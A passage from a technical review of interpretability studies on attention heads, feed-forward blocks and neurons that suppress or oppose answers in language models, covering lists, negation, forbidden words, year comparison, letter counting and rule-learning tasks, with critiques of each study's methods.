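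Removing the first head also changes the answer, because the second head can no longer find the word to copy and only recalls the fact. Yet with positive constants, neither head ever lowers the logit of the true or the false answer. An ablation that changes the model's answer is therefore not evidence of suppression unless researchers also measure the two logits separately, as Ortu and colleagues did for L10H7 and L11H10.

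## Answers the prompt rules out: lists, negation and forbidden words

In the factual-recall experiments, copy suppression helped only when the word in the prompt happened to be false. Other prompts rule out an answer that the model would otherwise give. A request for three Chinese cities rules out "Beijing" once the model has listed it, "What is not the capital of Spain?" rules out "Madrid", and an instruction can forbid a word. Lowering the excluded answer's score helps in these cases, but a model could also avoid that answer by giving it less support in the first place or by raising another answer's score further.

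### Lists without repeats

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analyzed only the lists in which all three answers were correct:

| List | Subjects | Correct lists, Llama | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 168 | 122 | 116 |
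| Songs | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

A model could produce such a list by promoting a different answer at each step, or by promoting all the answers at every step and then suppressing those already listed. The researchers measured the direct effect of each layer's attention heads and feed-forward block on the logits of the answers' first tokens. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward blocks promoted all three answers, regardless of which came next. Around layer 28 of 32, attention began to suppress the answers already listed, and the feed-forward blocks promoted them less. After listing "Beijing" and "Shanghai", the model therefore promotes "Beijing", "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou", then suppresses the first two.

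To find out which words in the prompt cause this, Yan and Jia split each layer's direct effect by the tokens its heads attend to. In the late layers, the part that came from attending to an earlier answer lowered that answer's score.

Feed-forward blocks cannot look back at other positions, so for them the researchers used a knockout. They set the attention from the last position to an earlier answer to zero in every head and every layer, ran the model again, and calculated

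block's use of the earlier answer = logit effect in the normal run − logit effect in the knockout run

From about layer 27, this difference was negative for the earlier answer and positive for answers not yet on the list. An earlier "Beijing" therefore leads the later blocks to lower "Beijing" and raise "Shanghai".

Yan and Jia conclude that the feed-forward blocks amplify a suppression that attention begins. The knockout doesn't establish that order, because it also removes any information about "Beijing" that the last position received in earlier layers, and the feed-forward blocks might respond to that information directly. Cutting the attention only from layer 28 on would distinguish the two possibilities.

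Late attention also lowers the logit of the question's subject, such as "China", which the model has not given as an answer. A mechanism that tracked used answers would not explain this, but copy suppression would, because attention in the middle layers copies the subject to the last position and raises its logit. This suggests that the late layers lower the logits of words from the prompt more generally.

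### Heads that both promote and suppress

Yan and Jia also checked whether separate heads promote and suppress tokens. They measured each head's effect on four tokens (the subject and the three answers). A head counted as promoting on a given prompt if its effect on any of the four was more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing if its effect on any of them was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often did one also tended to do the other, and most did both to a moderate degree.

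This is weaker evidence against specialized heads than it seems. A head that lowers "Beijing" and raises "Guangzhou" counts as both suppressing and promoting, although that is a single, useful function. A head that writes large vectors will also cross both thresholds more often. The thresholds are also relative to the other heads in the layer, so if those heads raise "Beijing" by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, a head that raises it by 0.2 counts as suppressing it. It would be more informative to measure how often each head's effect is below zero, separately for used and unused answers.

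### Building the negated concept

Unlike a list, a negated prompt doesn't have to contain the answer it rules out. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain "Madrid", so a head that suppresses copies has no earlier "Madrid" to attend to.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It had 162 questions in four wordings each, and paired each prompt with a version that replaced "not" with "indeed" or a similar word. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one in 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs, so the word does affect the model's output.

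The researchers considered two ways a model might name an animal that is not an amphibian. Under "suppression", the model makes animals in general more likely as answers, then makes amphibians less likely. Under "construction", it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which makes suitable answers such as "dog" more likely.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly by layer 4, from the model's state at "amphibian", whether "not" came before it. To find the layers that pass this information to the last position, the researchers let that position attend only to the first token and itself, a few layers at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14.

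They then used the logit lens to list the ten tokens that attention raised most and the ten it lowered most in each of layers 10 to 18. A separate language model judged whether any of these tokens were related to the negated concept or to the original one. In over 80% of the examples, at least one raised token fitted the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, at least one lowered token fitted the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "Europe". Both effects peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the model both constructs the negated concept and suppresses the original one, but relies more on construction.

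The two percentages depend partly on how easily a word can qualify as a match, and they don't measure how strongly attention raises or lowers any token. More words are incompatible with "gas" than are closely related to it, and each example has up to 90 raised tokens that could match. Applying the same judgment to prompts without "not" would show how many matches occur without the negation.

The later feed-forward blocks give some further support. The researchers split the blocks' outputs into more interpretable parts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In about 20 examples, they found 13 interpretable directions that raised words for the negated concept, but these came from only 8 of the examples. The tokens that such directions lowered were mostly uninterpretable.

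Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to later attention layers that promote words like "frog" because they are associated with "amphibian". Restricting attention from a chosen layer onward raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. They picked the layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. These layers are anti-task components on negated prompts, but they cause errors by promoting a wrong answer rather than suppressing the right one.

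### Weakening support for the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions from six benchmarks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

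For their main analysis of the mechanism, the researchers used Gemma 3-12B-IT and examples in which the model successfully switched to another answer. They looked for the heads whose attention changed most when they added the negation. One of these, L31H13, normally attends to words that carry information about the answer, such as "Spain", and its output supports "Madrid". In successful cases from two of the benchmarks, its attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% under negation.

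The researchers call this suppression, but they don't show that L31H13 lowers the logit of "Madrid". Suppose the head adds 2 to that logit on the original question and 0.5 on the negated one. Its contribution falls by 1.5, but it still raises the logit in both cases.

To measure how much these changes matter, Yoon and colleagues restored components to the values they had on the original question while the model processed the negated one. They scored the result by the gap g between the log-probabilities of the new answer and the original one:

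share of the shift undone = (g_negated − g_restored) / (g_negated − g_original)

If the new answer leads by 5 on the negated question and trails by 10 on the original one, a restoration that cuts its lead to 2 undoes 3/15, or 20%, of the shift. The results for Gemma 3-12B-IT, with changes in log-probability in nats, were:

| What the researchers restored | Original answer | New answer | Share of shift undone |
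|---|---|---|---|
| L31H13, contribution from answer-related words | +0.129 | −0.028 | 0.8% |
| All outputs of five heads | +3.438 | −2.336 | 21.4% |
| 256 neurons | +4.053 | −2.467 | 24.7% |
| The heads and neurons together | +4.937 | −4.548 | 35.2% |

The 0.129-nat increase makes the original answer only about 14% more probable. The five heads matter far more, since restoring random heads from the same layers undid only 2.1% of the shift. But some of the five have other roles, such as L25H8, which supports many answers of the right type. Removing it altogether raised the original answer by 1.468 nats, so weaker recall of that answer may not explain most of the five heads' effect.

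In Gemma 3-4B-IT, restoring five heads undid 29.5% of the shift, compared with 12.0% for random heads. This difference of 17.5 percentage points is close to the 19.3 points in the larger model.

Yoon and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting particular alternatives, such as "Paris". However, when they doubled the neurons' response to negation, the original answer fell by 8.26 nats and the new answer by 1.06, so the main effect was to lower the original answer relative to the new one. The neurons may promote favored alternatives in general, but here they also cause much of the suppression.

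Further tests used cases in which the models wrongly repeated the original answer. The researchers removed the contributions that selected heads took from answer-related words, doubled the neurons' response to negation, or did both. The table gives the share of answers that remained the same as the original, which was 100% before the change:

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
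| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |

Weakening recall through these heads changed few answers, except in the smallest model. Strengthening the neurons changed many more.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model's correction is often present but too weak. They used this idea to train Gemma 3-12B-IT toward an exaggerated version of its own response:

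target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

Suppose negation lowers the score of "Madrid" from 10 to 8 and raises that of "Paris" from 4 to 7. With β = 2.4, the targets are 5.2 and 11.2, so "Paris" leads by as much as "Madrid" did before. β must be larger when the model is more confident in its original answer. Training on one benchmark raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from that benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. Negation therefore usually shifts the model's scores in a useful direction, although training may also have changed how the model produces that shift.

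### Whether the two negation studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "suppression". Zhou and colleagues looked for tokens that attention lowers on the negated prompt. Yoon and colleagues compared the negated prompt with the original, so a head that merely supports "Madrid" less counts as suppressing it. A head whose contribution to "Madrid" falls from 2 to 0.5 would be evidence of suppression in Yoon's study but not in Zhou's.

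The studies also used different models and questions. Zhou and colleagues examined base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and negated a category such as "amphibian" that appears in the prompt. Yoon and colleagues examined instruction-tuned models and mostly excluded a single answer that the model had to recall. One of their models, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, is the tuned version of a model in the first study. Removing the selected heads' support for the original answer left 97.2% of its repeated answers in place, which agrees fairly well with the first study.

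The two studies differ on how the model arrives at its new answer. In the first, the answer that attention raises depends on what the prompt negates, as when "not gas" leads to "solid". In the second, the neurons tend to favor the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the original answer was not its usual choice under negation, but in only 34.2% when it was. If the model represented "not Madrid", it should not have shown this gap. The studies may differ because of their questions, since "not gas" leaves few options and "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands. Testing one model on both kinds of question would show whether this is the reason.

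The explanations for wrong answers can both be true, because a correction may be too weak in the same cases where later layers promote the wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the heads they selected supported the original answer more in failed cases, and did not find this in any of the four models. But the test covered only a few heads, so it does not rule out a role for the late attention layers that Zhou and colleagues describe.

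### Forbidding the correct answer

An instruction can also rule out an answer by naming it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-chat models to complete a statement truthfully in one word but never to use a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or another word such as "Florida". On facts the researchers had selected because the instruction had a strong effect, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

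They split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 feed-forward blocks and the initial embedding. If r_i is what component i adds to the final residual stream and L gives the log odds of the right answer, its importance is the average of

L(r_i with "California" forbidden + all other r_j with "Florida" forbidden) − L(all r_j with "Florida" forbidden)

This swaps one component's output but does not let later components react, so it measures only direct effects.

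Swapping the 35 most important components together, 28 heads and 7 feed-forward blocks, lowered the correct but forbidden answer as much as swapping all 1,057. Matching the full effect took 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The other 1,022 components may still include many more suppressors, because some of them raise the forbidden answer and could cancel the suppressors' effects.

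The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. Wang and colleagues also calculated a suppression score from each head's weights, which measures how much the head changes the logit of an attended token relative to other tokens. The average was −1.22 for the top ten heads and 0.12 for the rest. Individual heads varied widely:

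| Head | Role | Attention to the forbidden word | Suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18H9 | most important component | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| L31H27 | also among the 35 | 0.04% | −0.4 |

L31H27 is very unlikely to work by attending to the forbidden word and suppressing it. L19H13 attends to the word more than L31H27 does and has more suppressive weights, yet it is not among the 35 heads. So neither attention nor weights alone identify the heads that matter in this task.

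When the right answer was forbidden, the model usually gave its next-ranked answer that wasn't a variant of the forbidden word. For example, if its top choices were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" typically led to "Tennis". Suppressing the forbidden word and its variants would produce this result without a separate step to promote a replacement. With negation in Gemma, by contrast, favored alternatives also gain support.

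### When a forbidden word becomes more likely

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied instructions of the form "do not mention X" in nine models, with up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the instruction and the point of measurement. They found the forbidden word often became more likely after the instruction. They call this ironic rebound, a name taken from the effect in people who try not to think of something.

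The comparison does not separate the effect of forbidding X from the effect of mentioning it, because the neutral prompts left out the whole instruction. Models tend to repeat words from the text, so mentioning X could itself make them more likely to output it. Prompts that mention X without forbidding it would be a better control.

The researchers also switched off each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct. A few heads changed the forbidden word's logit by up to 4, some raising it and others lowering it. In a typical case, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were around layers 12 to 17.

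Mann and colleagues write that the vast majority of heads had essentially no effect, but they classify only 43.7% as neutral, with 29.7% suppressing the word and 26.7% amplifying it. Both can be true if most heads outside the neutral group have small effects, and in that case the percentages are little help in estimating how many heads matter.

### Dedicated heads or general ones

These heads might specialize in carrying out prohibitions, or they might be general copy-suppressing heads that the prompt puts to use. In Llama-2-chat, the output of the important heads looks general. Wang and colleagues calculated the suppression scores from the weights and token embeddings alone, so heads like L18H9 should suppress many of the words they attend to, with or without an instruction. These heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it was not, as copy-suppressing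 heads would, because such heads respond to words the model is about to predict.

These heads' attention may depend on something more specific to the task. Wang and colleagues took L18H9's query from a prompt that forbade the right answer and applied it to one that forbade a different word. The head's attention to the forbidden word was strongly correlated between the two cases. If the head attended only to the predicted answer, it should have largely ignored the other word. Earlier layers may therefore mark a word as forbidden, and the head may respond to that mark as well as to the prediction. The researchers could not fully explain the attention of any of these heads.

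The list and rebound studies both examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan and Jia measured only direct effects on the logits and found that, from about layer 28 onward, attention suppresses answers already given. Mann and colleagues measured total effects and found their strongest suppressing heads in layers 8 to 13. Some of these earlier heads may recognize the instruction or guide later heads without lowering the forbidden word's logit themselves, so the results don't necessarily mean that the model has two sets of suppressing heads.

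The most plausible account is that general heads do much of the suppression for lists and forbidden words, while other components determine when those heads act. This account is less plausible for negation, where the excluded answer is often absent from the prompt and much of the change comes from neurons. Researchers could test the account by removing the heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that directly suppress answers already listed, then measuring how the probabilities of forbidden words and of repeated words in ordinary text change. Both should rise if the heads are general, and neither should change much if the heads are dedicated to lists.

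## Components that oppose the correct answer in number and rule tasks

Copy suppression acts on words that already occur in the text. When a model compares two years or counts the letters in a word, the answer may not appear in the prompt, so a component that suppresses the correct answer in these tasks needs another explanation. Evidence for such components is thin for comparing years, ambiguous for counting letters, and strongest for rules that a model picks up from examples.

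### Comparing years in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17". Any two-digit continuation above 23 is valid. The researchers left out years like 1700 that GPT-2 stores as a single token, because the model never sees them split in two. If YY is the last two digits of the start year and p_y the probability of continuation y, the main score is

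probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would do even better, so the researchers also measured how sharply the probabilities change at the start year:

cutoff sharpness = p_{YY+1} − p_{YY−1}

This averaged 6.0%, so the model does respond to the start year.

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, taking replacement activations from the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01. Almost any end year is valid when the start year is 1701, so a patched component no longer separates the years before 1723 from those after it. The circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the last position, where the feed-forward blocks turn it into a preference for later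 years.

Blocks 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year, and block 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. Block 8 works mainly through the later blocks. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its paths through later blocks.

The probability difference was 72.7% when the circuit received the original sentences and the rest of the model received the 01 versions, and −36.6% when the inputs were swapped.

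### Whether any part of the circuit works against valid years

Hanna and colleagues do not identify any head, feed-forward block or neuron that works against valid years overall, though some of their results come close to showing one. Their method could have revealed such a component, because they patched all 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks one at a time and recorded how the score changed.

The circuit's heads raise the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary, so after "1723" they raise "23" most, which the task counts as wrong. This still helps the model, because the feed-forward blocks use it to locate the cutoff. The patching experiment would detect hardly any direct harm from the heads, because a head that reads 1701 instead of 1723 raises "01" instead of "23", and both are invalid.

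None of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 can make the comparison alone, because a neuron's output vector is fixed while the valid years change with the start year. The ten most important neurons together give a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one. Some of them act on many years at once, like the neurons in GPT-2 Medium that raise or lower year tokens as a group. The tenth most important neuron lowers all years when the start year falls in roughly the last ten years of the century. Most of the years it lowers are invalid, since few valid years remain that late in the century (only seven after 1792).

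For most of the circuit, raising the logits of valid years has the same effect as lowering those of invalid years, because only differences between logits matter.

Components outside the circuit may also blur the cutoff when they process the real start year, though the evidence is weak. When they received the 01 sentences instead, the cutoff sharpness rose from 6.0% to 8%, but the probability difference fell. The researchers did not trace the blurring to any component.

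Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a better candidate. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. This is a separate network that imitates the feed-forward blocks using many learned features, few of which are active at a time. The researchers picked the most influential features on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then examined them across all start years.

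One feature, which ranked 14th of 137, is active only for start years below 27. It promotes years in the same low range and suppresses later ones, which Goodfire describes as an inverse greater-than mechanism. The feature hurts the probability-difference score because it suppresses most of the valid years. But a war that began in 1711 is much more likely to have ended in 1715 than in 1785, and GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. The feature may therefore improve the prediction by making implausibly long wars less likely. In ordinary text, it is most active just before numbers under 31, which suggests that it promotes small numbers in general.

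Another feature suppresses odd years when the start year is odd. It affects both valid and invalid years, so it has little to do with the comparison. Both features belong to the imitation, not GPT-2 itself, and Goodfire selected them with a single prompt, so the evidence that anything in GPT-2 opposes valid years on the original task is weak.

When the sentence is reversed, as in "The war ended in the year 1723 and started in the year 17", the answer should be a year before 1723, but GPT-2 still predicts later ones. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit and that patching the circuit's components now improves the score. The same thing happens with "from the year 723 BC to the year 7". On these prompts, the whole circuit is made of anti-task components, although it is the same circuit that gives the right answer on other sentences. It produces wrong answers by favoring later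 years where earlier ones are correct, so no component needs to detect the right answer and lower it.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models often compute the right count for prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", but that components in the last layers suppress it.

The 12 models tested came from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, all released in 2024, and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models had to answer immediately, without intermediate reasoning. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly over the three counts, whatever the word.

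To check whether the models had the necessary information, the researchers trained linear probes to read the count from the residual stream and tested them on new words. At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80% accurate in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information is missing or harder to read by then.

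These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' 33%. Each letter had its own probe, with one class for words without the letter and one for each count that occurred in at least 1,000 words. For a rare letter such as "q", the only classes may be 0 and 1, in which case guessing would be right half the time. The probes show that the models represent much of the needed information, but not that any later component uses it.

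### Whether the last layers lower the right count

To find out where the right answer loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each attention layer and feed-forward block. They used about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly and tracked

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the right answer)

The table gives the average change in this gap, in percentage points:

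| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last feed-forward block | +4 | about 0 |
| Attention heads in the last layer | +9 | +0.2 |
| Last feed-forward block | +8 | +7.5 |

Datta and colleagues describe these changes as the components taking probability from the right answer. But the gap between the wrong and right answers can also widen while the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose that, before the last layer, the model gives the wrong count "1" a probability of 30%, the right count "2" 20%, and all other tokens 50%. If the last layer raises the logits of both counts by 1.1, their probabilities become 45% and 30%. The gap grows from 10 to 15 points, even though the right answer gains 10 points and the difference between the two counts' logits stays the same.

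Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-3B. The study also reports that the last layer raises the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in Llama. If these figures are percentage points and come from the same prompts, the right answer must have gained about 13 points in Qwen, because the last layer widened the gap between the two answers by only 17 points. In Llama, the right answer must have lost less than one point. The last layers would then mostly promote the wrong count and suppress the right one little or not at all.

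The choice of prompts also affects which components look like suppressors. On a prompt that the model gets wrong, the final gap is positive by definition, so some component must have widened it. A component that favors "1" on every prompt would look like a suppressor when the right count is 2 or 3 and helpful when it is 1.

The researchers found some separate evidence by activation patching. They paired prompts such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada", then moved activations from the first prompt (the clean one) into the second (the corrupted one). With Δ as the logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus the average logit of the two strongest alternatives,

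restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

For L32H4, a late head in Qwen2.5-3B, this was about −10% to −15%, so the head's output from the clean prompt worked against that prompt's correct answer. This is better evidence of opposition than the gap, because it compares logits and uses prompts where the model favored the correct count.

However, the researchers weighted each score by its absolute value when averaging. If nine scores are +0.01 and one is −0.15, the ordinary average is −0.006, but the weighted average is −0.09. The result for L32H4 could therefore come from a few cases with large scores.

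Datta and colleagues found similar patterns in both the larger models and the instruction-tuned models, but they did not ablate the late components and measure accuracy. Mean ablation would help separate the two explanations. If a component adds the same preference for "1" to every prompt, replacing its output with its average will change little. If it suppresses whichever count is correct, the same replacement should raise accuracy for all three counts.

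### Late feed-forward blocks that support the model's choice

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied late feed-forward blocks that support the model's choice instead of opposing it. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years.

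They patched 71 pairs of prompts in both directions to measure how much of the original choice each component can restore and how much is lost without it. The four components with the largest effects were attention layers 24 and 21 and feed-forward blocks 35 (the last in the model) and 31.

This counts against a general rule that the last feed-forward blocks suppress the answer a model has worked out. It does not rule out suppression by individual neurons, because the researchers patched whole blocks, and the neurons in a block that support the choice may outweigh those that oppose it. Also, unlike a letter count, a preference between rewards doesn't always have a right answer.

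In a related experiment, the model had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family, was short-term or long-term. The researchers used 160 pairs that the model classified correctly and restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 24 produced 47% of the full drop in the wrong answer's log-probability when that answer was "long", but only 23% when it was "short". Lowering the probability of "short" therefore takes more layers, which is consistent with the model answering "short" in all 15 of its mistakes on goals with a clear time horizon.

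In this experiment, making an answer less likely is part of doing the task correctly. Patching the residual stream replaces the combined output of every earlier layer, so the measurement doesn't identify any component that suppresses the answer.

### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested more directly whether heads oppose the correct answer, using tasks where a model has to infer a rule from examples. The study grew out of work on function vectors, which are averaged outputs of attention heads that can carry a task from one prompt to another. For example, adding the vector for antonyms makes a model produce antonyms without seeing any examples.

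Each prompt gives four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the label A or B, and then a fifth pair without a label. In the "hierarchical" family, the rule may be that the first digit is above 3, that the second digit is above 3, that the sum is above 7, or that the digits are equal. In the "modular" family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which gives six settings. The main measure, or readout, is

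R = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label)

Wang selected candidate heads using 192 prompts in each setting. Wang measured each head's direct logit attribution to the correct label relative to the other label, then subtracted its average attribution after shuffling the example labels. The remainder depends on how the labels match the digits. Wang chose the heads with a statistically significant remainder, along with the 20 to 27 heads with the largest attributions of either sign before the subtraction. This gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting, so most were chosen for their large attributions, whether or not they were also sensitive to the labels.

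The next step was a paired test. Each pair of prompts had the same final digits but examples of different rules. Wang ran the prompt with the other rule and replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from the original prompt. The effect of the head is

d = average of (R_patched − R_other rule) / (R_original − R_other rule)

Suppose R is 1.2 on the original prompt and −0.8 on the other, a difference of 2. If inserting a head's contribution raises the −0.8 to −0.4, then d = 0.4/2 = 0.2. If it lowers the −0.8 to −1.1, then d = −0.3/2 = −0.15. Wang calls heads with a significant d of at least 0.05 "writers" and those with a significant d of −0.05 or less "cancellers".

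The average includes only the 96 to 121 of 200 pairs where changing the rule moved R by more than 0.5 in the right direction, so the roles describe prompts on which the model responds to the rule. Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six settings, counting a head twice if it appears in both rule families.

A canceller may reduce R by raising the other label instead of lowering the correct one, because R is the difference between the two. It is therefore an anti-task component on these prompts, but not necessarily a negative head.

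### Removing the two groups

Wang then kept the groups fixed and zero-ablated them on 500 new prompts per setting:

| Setting | Change in R without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
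| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised both R and accuracy in all six settings. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, or 12 to 34 more correct answers out of 500. Removing the writers lowered R in every setting.

In the smallest model on the hierarchical task, the two groups almost exactly cancel, so removing all 14 heads at once has almost no net effect on the answer, although each group alone shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.3. In every setting, the effect of removing both groups is within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects. Self-repair therefore seems to distort this comparison less than it does for the two negative heads in the indirect-object task.

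Ranking heads only by the size of their effect can also miss most of the writers or most of the cancellers, depending on the setting. Wang listed the 20 heads whose mean ablation changed R most in either direction. The lists for the hierarchical settings contained 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers, while those for the modular settings contained 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

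### Whether the model follows the rule better without cancellers

The unmodified accuracies of 55% to 61% may be no better than always giving the same answer. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, and so are the four rules in each family, the condition holds for 39% of pairs in the hierarchical family and 29% in the modular one, so always giving the more common label would score 61% and 71%. Wang does not report the balance of labels, so these figures may differ if the prompts were drawn another way.

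Several results would make sense if ablation mainly shifts the model toward one label. Zero-ablating the writers in Pythia-1B lowered accuracy to 41.6% on the hierarchical task and 31.2% on the modular one, close to the 39% and 29% expected from always choosing the rarer label. With mean ablation, the accuracies were:

| Rule family | Always the more common label (calculated) | Unmodified | Cancellers averaged | Writers averaged | Both averaged |
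|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 61% | 54.6–60.8% | 61.8–62.8% | 43.0–56.2% | 57.6–63.4% |
| Modular | 71% | 54.6–56.2% | 56.0–58.4% | 59.6–63.4% | 64.4–67.4% |

On the modular task, averaging the writers improved accuracy more than averaging the cancellers, and averaging both improved it most. If the model's accuracy depends on following the rule, averaging heads that carry the rule to the answer should not improve it. A shift toward predicting the more common label would explain the improvement.

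A shift of this kind could also change the average R. On the modular task, adding 0.4 to the log odds of the more common label in every prompt would raise the average by about 0.16, as much as removing the cancellers did in Pythia-410M. To produce the rise of 0.29 on the hierarchical task, the shift would have to be about 1.3, which is less plausible.

The paired test does not have this problem. A head that favors label A equally in both prompts of a pair has no effect on d, because the replacement changes nothing. The division into writers and cancellers is therefore better supported than the claim that cancellers make the model less accurate. Reporting accuracy separately for prompts whose answer is A and prompts whose answer is B would show how much of the gain comes from a shift between labels. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads would be another useful control.

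The prompts also have a smaller problem, because their examples can fit more than one rule. In Wang's prompt, the examples are 3,5 (A), 1,2 (B), 4,5 (A) and 2,3 (B), and the model has to label 6,3. The intended rule is that a pair is A if its sum is above 7, which makes 6,3 an A. But the examples also fit the rule that a pair is A if its second digit is above 3, which makes 6,3 a B. The two rules give the same label for 48 of the 64 possible pairs, so with random digits, four examples would fit both rules 32% of the time. In a quarter of those cases, the rules would give different labels for the last pair. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore sometimes give the wrong answer, and a head that supports another rule consistent with the examples could be counted as a canceller.

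### What the cancellers read and where they sit

Wang also found that writers place 34% to 52% of their attention on the example labels, while cancellers place 9 to 17 percentage points less there and more on the comma and space before each label. But the direct effect of 20 of the 27 cancellers comes mostly from the digits and labels, because a position can contribute a lot even if it receives little attention.

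In Pythia-410M, L11H4 has the most negative direct effect of any canceller on both rule families, and almost all of that effect comes from the example labels. When Wang kept the head's attention weights but shuffled the value vectors among the positions, the negative effect shrank by 82% on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular one. The head's output therefore depends on which labels it attends to, and the head does more than add a fixed preference for A or B.

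This could be a form of copy suppression, since the labels A and B already occur in the prompt and earlier heads may predict one of them. Consistent with this, 23 of the 27 cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer. One could test this by replacing the earlier writers' output and checking whether L11H4 still attends to the same label, as McDougall and colleagues did with the name movers and L10H7.

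Wang describes the cancellers as clustering in early to middle layers. They are in layers 8 to 19, while some writers in the two 24-layer models are as late as layers 21 to 23. But in Pythia-1B, which has only 16 layers, all the cancellers are in the second half. In the letter-counting case, by contrast, Datta and colleagues place the opposition in the last two layers.

### The same heads on other tasks

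The groups kept their roles when Wang identified them on one rule family and ablated them on the other. Removing the cancellers raised R by 0.10 to 0.33, depending on the model and the direction of the transfer. But both families use the same prompt format and labels, so this is a fairly easy test.

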